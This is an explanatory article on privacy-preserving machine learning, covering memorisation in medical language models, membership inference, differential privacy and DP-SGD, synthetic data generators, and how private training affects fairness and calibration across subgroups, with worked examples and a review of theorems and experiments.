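# Privacy-preserving training and its effects on fair and reliable model behaviour

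## What private training does and how fairness and reliability are measured

Privacy-preserving training fits a machine-learning model to personal records while limiting what anyone can later learn from the model about a particular person. Two methods are in wide use. Differentially private training caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. In the synthetic-data approach, a generator model learns from the real records and produces artificial ones, which later work uses instead. Either method can reduce accuracy, and the reduction can be larger for small groups and unusual cases than for everyone else.

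Private training methods exist because models memorise some individual records, closely enough for an outsider to extract them, as well as learning general patterns. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned (further trained) several language models to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Diagnostic accuracy rose, but the models also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that US law protects. The team also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other sensitive material, such as family relationships and treatment details.

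A raw count of this kind can overstate memorisation, because a capable model also produces text that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training set as a baseline. Li and colleagues instead compared two models on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III collection. Me-LLaMA, a language model with further training on medical text, reproduced runs of 30 consecutive tokens (word fragments) in 15.32% of cases. Llama 2, which lacked that training, did so in 0.10% of cases, a difference too large for guesswork to explain.

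The extent of memorisation varies widely between models. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports that attacks on a health-record model reconstructed the histories of training patients hardly better than those of patients outside the training data. Only randomly assigned labels, planted in the data for the test, left a weak trace. Earlier work reviewed in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) links leakage to model size, duplicated records and the attacker's choice of prompts. Since nobody knows in advance which records a model will memorise, a general remedy has to act on all of them. It therefore also weakens what the model learns from rare cases, which it may have to memorise to get right.

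### Membership inference

The standard test for leakage is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A successful attack can itself do harm, because learning that someone's record is in an HIV clinic's dataset reveals a diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game. A challenger draws a dataset, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that dataset or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record, may query the model, and guesses whether the record came from the training dataset.

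The simplest attack uses the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training aims to reduce. A low loss on a record suggests that the model trained on it. Against a classifier of small photographs, Carlini and colleagues found this attack right 60% of the time, where a coin toss would score 50%. Yet it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which it rates as most likely to be members. Average accuracy can also understate an attack. One that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has an average accuracy of about 50.05%, but so does a practically useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of members that an attack finds (its true-positive rate) while it wrongly names very few non-members (a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less).

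The choice of measure also matters for fairness. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit by Knolle and colleagues of medical-imaging models, in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could infer membership almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented subgroups.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits every such attack at once, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of a randomised procedure M, such as a training run that outputs a model. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

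Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The two datasets can be swapped, so the inequality limits both increases and decreases in probability. Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without a certain patient's record, adding the record could raise it to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1 and nearly 30% at ε = 8.

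The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes whose probabilities change by more than the factor ε permits. Practitioners set δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual choice of ε below 1 for simple database statistics and at up to 10 for deep learning.

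These numbers limit membership inference. *That which we call private* (2019) explains that under (ε, δ)-DP, an attack's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. An attacker who tolerates one false positive in a thousand can therefore find at most about 0.27% of members at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100%, so it does not limit the attack. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives a related proof that an attacker who starts from even odds is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), or 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

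These figures make ε = 8 look close to worthless because they assume the worst procedure that could have that ε and an attacker who has already narrowed the possibilities to two. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, consider an attacker who must instead pick the true record from a list of equally likely candidates. At ε = 8 the guarantee prevents a reliable guess once the list has about 18 entries. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analyse a specific procedure rather than assuming the worst one. For one realistic training run, the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow a true-positive rate of 99.95% at a false-positive rate of 10%, whereas an exact analysis of the same run caps it at 61%. They also warn against comparing ε across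 different values of δ, because a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. On its own, ε is therefore a rough measure of privacy, most useful for comparing runs of the same algorithm at the same δ.

The guarantee covers a single record, but one person may have several. If a dataset holds ten scans of one patient and the guarantee covers single scans, the factor for that patient is e^(10ε) when δ = 0. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore distinguish example-level privacy from user-level privacy, which treats everything from one person as a single record. DP also does not hide facts about the population. It permits a model to learn from thousands of patients that smoking is associated with lung disease, and then to predict lung disease for a smoker whose record it never saw.

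### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats. DP-SGD is the differentially private version. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form now standard for deep networks.

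1. The algorithm picks each of the N records independently with probability B/N, so that a batch holds B records on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It compares the length of each gradient with the clipping norm C. A longer gradient shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) does not change.
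4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds to every coordinate of the sum an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by B, multiplies by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the model's parameters.
6. It enters the privacy cost of the step in a running account.

Clipping and noise depend on each other. Without clipping, a single strange record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. With clipping, adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C blurs that movement. (A record unlike the others tends to have a long gradient and so loses more to clipping, which is one reason why some subgroups suffer more than others.)

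DP-SGD is slow because deep learning hardware handles averaged gradients much more efficiently than separate ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) report in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that 30 passes through a set of nature photographs took 8 hours without privacy, while a single pass with DP-SGD took 3.5 hours.

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant to track the total privacy loss over training. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a given record in the training data and its probability without that record. This loss is random because training adds random noise. The accountant bounds the moments of the loss (summaries of its distribution) at each step, adds up the logarithms of these bounds over all steps, and converts the total into an ε for the chosen δ. A tighter bound lowers the ε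 that a trainer can prove without changing the training. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with ε ≈ 9.34 from the best earlier method.

Berrada and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how the settings combine over T steps:

ε ≈ B√T / (σN).

ε halves if the noise doubles, or if the number of records doubles at the same batch size. It doubles if the batch size doubles or the number of steps quadruples. The rule is useful only for estimating relative changes in ε. In the example just given, it yields 0.25, a fifth of the accountant's figure, because it leaves out constants and the dependence on δ.

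The noise that reaches the model is the noise in the averaged gradient. It is proportional to σ/B, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the noise-batch ratio in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Rearranging the rule of thumb shows that this ratio is about √T/(εN), so at the same ε and number of steps, a hospital with 10,000 patients must accept a hundred times as much noise as a network with a million. Batch size does not appear in this expression, but the expression is approximate, and in practice private training gains substantially from very large batches. McKenna and colleagues trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and found that extra computation sometimes brought little or no improvement without more data or a larger ε. The best model size for a given amount of computation was typically at least ten times smaller with privacy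 than without.

A published ε can also understate the privacy loss by leaving out hyperparameter tuning. Trainers try many learning rates, batch sizes and clipping norms, and results depend heavily on the choice, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Each trial on the real data leaks a little more information. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they did not count repeated runs, so their ε values are underestimates.

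PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) is a well-known alternative to DP-SGD. It splits the sensitive data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, the algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the labels with the highest noisy counts. The original experiments needed 250 teachers, so the method takes a lot of compute for large models.

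### Kinds of generator, and which of them carry a guarantee

Synthetic data generators range from simple counting methods to complex deep learning methods, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Counting methods suit tabular data. They count how many real records fall into each cell of several small tables, such as age by diagnosis and diagnosis by district, and the private versions add noise to every count. A graphical model, which specifies which columns depend directly on each other, then combines the small tables into one distribution over complete records, and the software draws artificial records from it.

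A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into artificial records, and the second learns to tell these from real ones. Only the second network receives real data, so a private version can train it with DP-SGD and train the first in the ordinary way.

For text, the generator is usually a language model. Developers can fine-tune it on the real documents with DP-SGD and then have it write new ones. Another approach takes less compute and uses prompts without changing the model's parameters. The model writes candidate texts, and developers choose which to keep and vary using noisy counts of how many real documents are closest to each candidate. Putting real documents in the prompt and asking for similar ones doesn't protect privacy in this way, because the model can copy from the prompt.

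Synthetic data can still expose real records. A generator with enough capacity can memorize a patient's record and reproduce it, and ordinary training does not limit the probability of this. DP is a property of the procedure that processes the real records, so a formal guarantee has to come from how the generator was trained. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) makes the same point in its guidance for practitioners, and adds that they must understand every component of the generator. For instance, if a language model was originally trained on the sensitive documents without DP, private fine-tuning afterward does not give those documents a guarantee. If the generator's training does satisfy DP, anyone can generate as many records as they like without further privacy loss, because generating them does not use the real data again.

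Many suppliers rely instead on similarity metrics, such as the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that these metrics are not a privacy mechanism, because they are not based on a formal definition of privacy. This seems right, since a distance computed on one batch of output does not bound what the next batch, or the generator itself, would reveal. The paper also reports that half of the leading vendors offer DP generators.

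### Measures of fairness and reliability

A privacy guarantee does not cover how well the resulting model works for anyone. An example with invented figures shows what the usual measures detect. Suppose a hospital trains a model to flag patients who may have a disease, once without privacy and once with DP-SGD. It tests both versions on 100 patients from each of two subgroups, A and B. In each subgroup, 20 of the patients are ill.

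| Model and subgroup | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Well, cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private, A | 18 | 2 | 4 | 76 | 94% |
| Non-private, B | 16 | 4 | 6 | 74 | 90% |
| Private, A | 17 | 3 | 5 | 75 | 92% |
| Private, B | 10 | 10 | 12 | 68 | 78% |

In *SoK*, a survey of why private learning can be unfair, Yao and Juarez (2025) express most group fairness measures as the difference in a performance metric between subgroups. When the metric is accuracy, this difference is the accuracy gap, which is 14 percentage points for the private model. Many of the studies they survey report only this gap.

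Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each subgroup. Here the model flags 22 patients out of 100 in every row, so the private model satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though it misses half of the ill patients in B. The measure makes sense when a positive decision gives someone a benefit, such as a loan, but much less sense for a diagnosis.

Equalized odds compares each kind of error separately across groups. The private model finds 85% of the ill patients in A and 50% in B, and it wrongly flags 6.25% of the well patients in A and 15% in B. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger of the two differences, which is 35 percentage points in this example.

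All of these measures depend on the threshold at which a risk score becomes a flag, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. An AUC gap is the difference in AUC between two subgroups or, as Berrada and colleagues compute it, between a subgroup and the whole population. If private training lowered every score in subgroup B by the same amount, B's AUC would stay the same, but more of its ill patients would fall below the threshold. Demelius and colleagues found a similar divergence on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, where DP-SGD at ε = 5 worsened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap. Two studies that use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

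Theoretical work mostly uses the loss, because it responds to small changes that leave every decision as it was. For a classifier the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for an ill patient, the patient still gets a flag at a threshold of 0.5, but the loss rises by about 0.41. A subgroup's excess loss is its average loss under the private model minus its average loss under the non-private one. (In optimisation theory a similar term means something else, the loss above the lowest that any setting of the parameters could reach.)

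Calibration, which concerns reliability more than fairness, is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of illness, about 80 should be ill. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands of confidence and averages the mismatch across the bands. It can hide differences between subgroups. If 50 of those patients belong to group A and 50 to group B, and 45 in A and 35 in B are ill, the total is still 80. But the model understates the risk for A, where 90% are ill, and overstates it for B, where 70% are.

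Some definitions of fairness exclude one another, so no model can be expected to do well on every measure. Fairness gaps are also hard to measure in small subgroups. If group B has 20 ill patients, one more missed diagnosis lowers the detection rate by five percentage points, and the noise in DP-SGD makes results vary between training runs. Partly for this reason, Berrada and colleagues repeated training with 20 random seeds. A gap from a single run on a small subgroup deserves little weight.

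### Whether the model is unfair, and whether privacy made it so

The accuracy gap of 14 points in the example answers one question, whether the private model treats the subgroups unequally. It does not yet show what privacy contributed. For that one has to subtract the gap that was there already:

(private gap) − (non-private gap) = 14 − 4 = 10 points.

Privacy lowered accuracy by 2 points for A and 12 points for B. B's extra loss is the disparate impact of privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported this kind of effect, with a bigger gap between subgroups in their private models than in the non-private ones. A model can also perform worse for one subgroup without privacy being the cause. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, may diagnose poor patients badly with or without DP-SGD, in which case removing DP-SGD would not help them. Enough noise makes any model guess at random, which is equally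 inaccurate for every subgroup, so a narrower gap means little unless each subgroup's accuracy is reported alongside it.

The subtraction also needs a suitable non-private model, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Many experiments turn on DP-SGD but keep the learning rate and other settings that worked without it. This isolates the effect of the algorithm, but it may attribute to privacy some harm caused by settings that a competent trainer would change. Tuning each model separately is closer to practice, but it changes the settings along with the algorithm and, as Demelius and colleagues point out, the tuning itself leaks more private information. If the law forbids releasing a non-private medical model, doctors cannot use it however it is tuned, and the fairer comparison is with whatever they use now.

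## What can be proved about any private learner

An experiment with DP-SGD can show that a subgroup lost accuracy, but not whether a better private algorithm would have avoided the loss. Some theorems apply to every differentially private learner, because their proofs assume nothing about the learner except that it is private, so the harm they identify cannot be removed by any future private algorithm. Each theorem also makes assumptions about the data or about what counts as fair, and published results appear to conflict mostly because these assumptions differ.

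### Why accuracy can require memorising rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models a population as a mixture of many kinds of case, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. All cases of a kind share the same correct label. A few kinds are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the population (a "long tail"). The learner does not know how frequent any kind is and cannot infer one kind's label from the others.

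Suppose one of the N training records is a singleton, the only record of its kind. The kind may have a frequency of around 1/N, in which case similar records will probably appear again and the model will benefit from having learned the label. Or the record may be an outlier so rare that its label will hardly ever matter. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single record. If it ignores singletons to avoid fitting outliers, it also misses kinds that matter, so it has to fit both to come close to the best possible accuracy.

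Feldman measures memorisation of a record as a difference between two probabilities: that the model labels the record correctly after training on the whole dataset, and that it does so after training without that record. His main theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 records and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/N. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and the error of a learner that does not fit the singletons is about 7 percentage points higher.

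The loss of accuracy can differ between subgroups. In another of Feldman's examples, two subgroups each contain 5,000 kinds, but one supplies 50,000 records and the other only 10,000. Capping each record's memorisation at 0.5 raises the error by about 1.5 points in the larger subgroup and 3.5 points in the smaller. With ten labels, a privacy budget of ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, has the same effect on error. The increase also depends on a subgroup's diversity, and is about 3.1 points for one with 50,000 records but 25,000 kinds.

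The assumption that other kinds are no help is strong. If a model can infer the label of a rare case from common cases, it does not need to memorise that label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Some direct evidence that they do comes from Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who later identified memorised examples in several image datasets and found that removing them from training reduced accuracy significantly.

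### How many similar records a private learner needs

Differential privacy limits memorisation, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a model gets a rare case right with probability 0.05 when the training data contain no similar record. Now add k similar records, and assume pure ε-DP, meaning δ = 0. Each added record can multiply the probability of a right answer by at most e^ε. It can also divide the probability of a wrong answer, which starts at 0.95, by at most e^ε. The probability of a right answer is therefore at most the smaller of

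0.05·e^(kε) and 1 − 0.95·e^(−kε).

| Privacy budget | 1 similar record | 3 records | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ε = 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 13.6% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 1 | 13.6% | 95.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The bounds depend on k and ε only through their product, kε. At ε = 1, a model with one record to learn from is wrong at least 86% of the time, while with three records it could be right up to 95% of the time. At ε = 8, the guarantee hardly limits memorisation even of a unique record. Feldman proves the first of the two bounds in a general form that allows for δ, but a δ of 10⁻⁵ would change the figures for ε = 1 by less than 0.01 percentage points. Under user-level privacy, k counts people instead of records.

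These figures are ceilings, and a real algorithm may do much worse, but for a yes-or-no label a simple private learner reaches the ceiling. It subtracts the number of "no" labels in a group from the number of "yes" labels, adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1/ε, and answers according to the sign. If all k records agree, it is wrong with probability ½·e^(−kε). No ε-DP learner that would toss a coin without these records can do better. At ε = 1 this error is 18% with one record and 2.5% with three. The learner can handle any number of separate groups at the same ε, because each record belongs to only one.

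For a single group, the definition of privacy therefore limits accuracy only when the group is tiny or ε is small. At ε = 1, it does not prevent a model from predicting accurately for 300 patients who all share one pattern. If a group of this size still loses accuracy, the cause may be the training algorithm, since DP-SGD spreads its clipping and noise over the whole model instead of counting votes in a known group. The task may also require the model to learn many things about the group, not just one label. Or the 300 patients may have nothing relevant in common, in which case k is 1 for each of them.

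### Groups made up of many rare kinds

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) study groups of this last type. In their model, a few common kinds make up most of the population. The minority, a share s of the population, consists of very many equally rare kinds. The number of rare kinds grows in proportion to the number of records, so collecting more data adds more kinds without adding more records of each. To show that real data can look like this, they sorted 160,000 photographs of celebrities by 40 yes-or-no attributes and found many combinations with just one photograph each.

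Their central lemma concerns any kind with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records. Every (ε, δ)-DP learner mislabels such a kind with probability above (1 − q)/3, where q is the highest probability that any label had before training. With two equally likely labels, that bound is one in six. At ε = 0.1 the lemma covers kinds with fewer than about seven records. At ε = 1 the threshold is below one record, so the lemma covers no kind that appears in the data. A second threshold, ln(1/(2δ)), applies however small ε is, and for δ = 10⁻⁵ it is about eleven records.

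A private learner can therefore do well overall, because common kinds dominate the average, and still fail the minority. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the minority's error exceeds the overall error by at least

γ₀ · (1 − q)(1 − s)/3

for any private learner that is accurate on kinds above the threshold. The factor γ₀ approaches 1 as the rare kinds multiply and ε approaches zero. With two equally likely labels and a minority of 20%, the guaranteed gap is 13 percentage points at most, though an actual gap may be larger.

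The paper also contains a stronger theorem, with a gap of at least 50 points at ε below 1.11 even though the overall error is under 2.5%. The weaker theorem is safer to rely on, because the stronger one assumes a learner that never errs on a kind with more than one record, and a private learner apparently cannot meet that condition. Suppose a kind has two records and both labels change from "no" to "yes". The learner would have to go from never answering "yes" to always answering "yes", but at ε = 1.11 and δ = 0.01, differential privacy allows the probability of answering "yes" to rise from zero to only about 4%.

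Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extreme privacy can narrow the gap, because the model then fails on common kinds too. With 100,000 records, a minority of 20% and common kinds that each make up a tenth of the population, their theorem applies only when ε is below 0.0001.

### Exact fairness under pure differential privacy

Other impossibility results do not depend on rarity. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded that in some cases a private learner cannot make error rates exactly equal across groups, even if it knows the whole population distribution. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof, because the classifier that was supposed to become unfair on a slightly altered population remains fair. He then used a different argument to prove a stronger theorem. If a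 learner satisfies pure ε-DP and guarantees a classifier that is at least approximately fair for every population, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

The proof uses the fact that, under pure DP, an outcome that is impossible on one dataset is also impossible on every neighbouring dataset, because e^ε times zero is zero. A chain of neighbouring datasets connects any dataset to any other, so if the learner can produce a classifier from one dataset, it can produce it from all of them, though the probability may be tiny. To guarantee fairness, every classifier the learner might produce must therefore be fair for every possible population.

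No useful classifier passes that test. Suppose a classifier approves some person in group A and refuses some person in group B. It would be grossly unfair to B, on any common measure, in a population where almost everyone in A resembles the first person and deserves refusal, while almost everyone in B resembles the second and deserves approval.

Agarwal's theorem holds for every finite ε, even a million, so it has little to do with how strong the privacy is. It depends on requiring certainty, whereas DP-SGD has a δ above zero and most users would accept a model that is very likely to be approximately fair for the population they serve. Under requirements like these, Cummings and colleagues give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability and keeps its accuracy. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) also presents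 two private algorithms that promote equalized odds. One adjusts a model's decisions after training and needs to know each person's group when deciding, while the other builds fairness into training and does not need this information. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms do not contradict the impossibility result, because they do not satisfy pure DP.

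Exact fairness can also be unattainable without any privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) considers equal opportunity, which requires a model to approve the same share of deserving people in each group. For some populations, no classifier that meets this requirement exactly is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, restated here as a lending decision, approving everyone is right 65% of the time. Refusing the least promising applicants, who all belong to one group, would raise accuracy to 68.75%, but it would also turn away most of that group's deserving applicants. To restore equality, the lender would have to refuse many deserving applicants in the other group, which would lower accuracy by more than the first step raised it. Such conflicts arise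 only when the available information does not fully determine the right answer, as is usual in lending and medicine.

### Why the effect on fairness can shrink with more data

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves a more encouraging result, a bound on how far privacy can move several fairness measures, including the accuracy gap, demographic parity and equalized odds, from their values in the non-private model.

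The argument is easiest to follow for output perturbation, which trains a model in the ordinary way and then adds noise to its finished parameters. Under the argument's assumptions, changing one of N records moves the best parameters by a distance of order 1/N. Noise of order 1/(Nε) in each parameter is enough to hide that change. Across all d parameters, the noise has length of order √d/(Nε), so the private model stays close to the non-private one.

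The second step goes from parameters to decisions. A prediction's margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. Noise can change whether a prediction is right only if it is large enough to overcome the margin. Combining the two steps gives

change in fairness ≤ constant × χ × √d/(Nε),

where χ is an average of one divided by the margin, adjusted for how sensitive each margin is to the parameters. Subgroups whose cases lie near the decision boundary have a larger χ and so a weaker guarantee. For DP-SGD the bound shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

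Mangold and colleagues calculated that training logistic regression privately at ε = 1 would change their measure of accuracy differences between the sexes by at most 9.75 percentage points on 182,339 celebrity photographs. On 1,498,050 records from folktables, a dataset based on the US census, the limit was 0.26 points. Both limits hold with 99% probability, and the observed changes were smaller. The bound applies in both directions, so with enough data, privacy cannot make a model much fairer either, and a large gap in the non-private model will mostly remain. The roles of N and χ also fit Yao and Juarez's conclusion that a small dataset, combined with unequal distances from the decision boundary, is the only condition that may be sufficient for privacy to worsen disparities.

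The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters has such a loss, but deep networks do not. The first step of the proof needs a tight bound on the distance between the private and the non-private model, and nobody has one for deep networks.

The bound is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' theorem where the loss is convex, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a model has one parameter for each rare kind, and the number of kinds grows in proportion to N. Then √d/N shrinks towards zero, but at small ε the minority's extra error does not disappear, because the margins shrink too. Only one record influences the parameter for a singleton kind, so that parameter and the margin are of order 1/N, while the noise in the parameter is of order 1/(Nε). More data reduces both at the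 same rate, and at small ε the noise remains larger than the margin. In the formula, χ grows as fast as N and cancels the benefit of more data.

The two results describe different ways for a dataset to grow. If a hospital network doubles its records by seeing twice as many patients with each condition, the effect of privacy on fairness should shrink. If the new records mostly contain conditions and combinations the network has never seen, rare cases remain as vulnerable to accuracy loss as before. Averages can hide this loss, since a large subgroup's overall accuracy may barely change while accuracy for its few unusual members falls sharply.

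### Whether privacy can narrow a gap

Noise does not always widen the difference between groups. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, prove that it can do either, depending on the data. They measure how easily the best classifier can separate positive from negative cases by a quantity called Chernoff information, C. The error of that classifier is at most e^(−C), so a higher C means an easier problem. If each class follows a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and both classes of a group have the same variance, then adding noise of variance η² to the inputs gives

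C = (distance between the class means)² / (8 × (variance + η²)).

The unfairness measure is the difference in C between the two groups. In one of their examples, C is 5.8 for one group and 4.5 for the other. Noise with η² = 1 reduces these to 4.9 and 1.0, so the difference grows from 1.3 to 3.9. In another example, the values fall from 0.4 and 11.5 to 0.4 and 0.7, so the difference shrinks from 11.1 to 0.3. The gap closes here because the better-served group loses nearly all its advantage. Neither group gains, since noise always lowers C under the formula. Nichani and colleagues nonetheless describe such cases as privacy helping fairness.

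The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but these are much narrower than "any private learner" suggests. It assumes a separate classifier for each group, and it measures privacy by the amount of noise in the inputs instead of by ε. It also describes how well a classifier can label noisy inputs, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD usually receives clean ones. This difference matters in the example because the classes are equally common and have equal variance, so the best boundary lies halfway between the two means with or without noise. A learner with enough noisy training data would find the same boundary and lose no accuracy on clean inputs in either group.

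## Experiments on small models: who loses accuracy

No theorem yet gives a useful estimate of how much accuracy a subgroup will lose when a deep network is trained with DP-SGD, so researchers measure the drop by training the same model with and without it. The first experiments suggested that small groups lose the most accuracy. Later experiments found exceptions, and researchers then began to disagree about whether badly chosen training settings cause much of the effect.

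### The four tasks of 2019

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov began this line of work. In their best-known experiment, a network learned to classify faces by sex from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. But the two sets of faces came from different photo collections, so the larger drop may reflect an unfamiliar style of picture as well as skin colour. The 5,000 test photographs had the same split, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people, and one extra error among them lowers that group's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

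A second experiment with faces avoids the first of these problems. It used 60,000 photographs from one collection, divided into 72 subgroups by age, sex and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and accuracy fell most where the non-private model was already weak, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise as "the poor become poorer". However, the network's task was to estimate age, so the correct answer for a face in a small subgroup could also be an uncommon one.

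The next task was to tell positive from negative tweets, with 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε below 10, the privately trained model did not reach non-private accuracy after two days of training. To make the task easier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave each tweet, with 90% probability, an extra emoji that revealed both its sentiment and its dialect. Every model then classified the standard English tweets almost perfectly, but accuracy on the African-American English tweets fell much further with private training than without it. This is weak evidence about dialect, because a model could classify most tweets from the emoji alone. The private model probably failed to learn the meaning of two emojis that each appeared in about 450 tweets.

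The task with photographs of plants and animals had eight categories, ranging from birds, with 20,574 images, to ray-finned fish, with 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large categories but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognised them well from relatively few images. A small category may therefore lose little accuracy if it is easy to recognise.

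Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained next-word prediction models with federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends back only the changes. The participants were 80,000 Reddit users, and ε was above 10. The private and non-private models both predicted about 18% of words correctly overall, but the private model was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with extremely small ones.

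The people who gained mostly posted emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder. The private model favoured the most common tokens, so it predicted the placeholder well. This benefit is partly an artefact, because a phone keyboard that suggested a placeholder would help nobody. Still, the experiment clearly shows that two models with the same average accuracy can be accurate for different people.

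### When the minority is not very small

The darker-skinned faces and the African-American English tweets each made up less than 2% of their datasets. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) tested whether a milder imbalance has the same effect. They trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. With 30% men, DP-SGD added about 5 points to the accuracy gap between women and men at both ε = 4.98 and ε = 16.2. With 0.1%, or 30 men, the gap reached 52 points at ε = 4.98 and 19 points at ε = 16.2.

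Between these extremes, cutting the number of men from 9,000 to 300 hardly changed the gap, so the small number of men alone cannot explain the 5 points. Something about the men's photographs may have made smiles harder to learn under noise.

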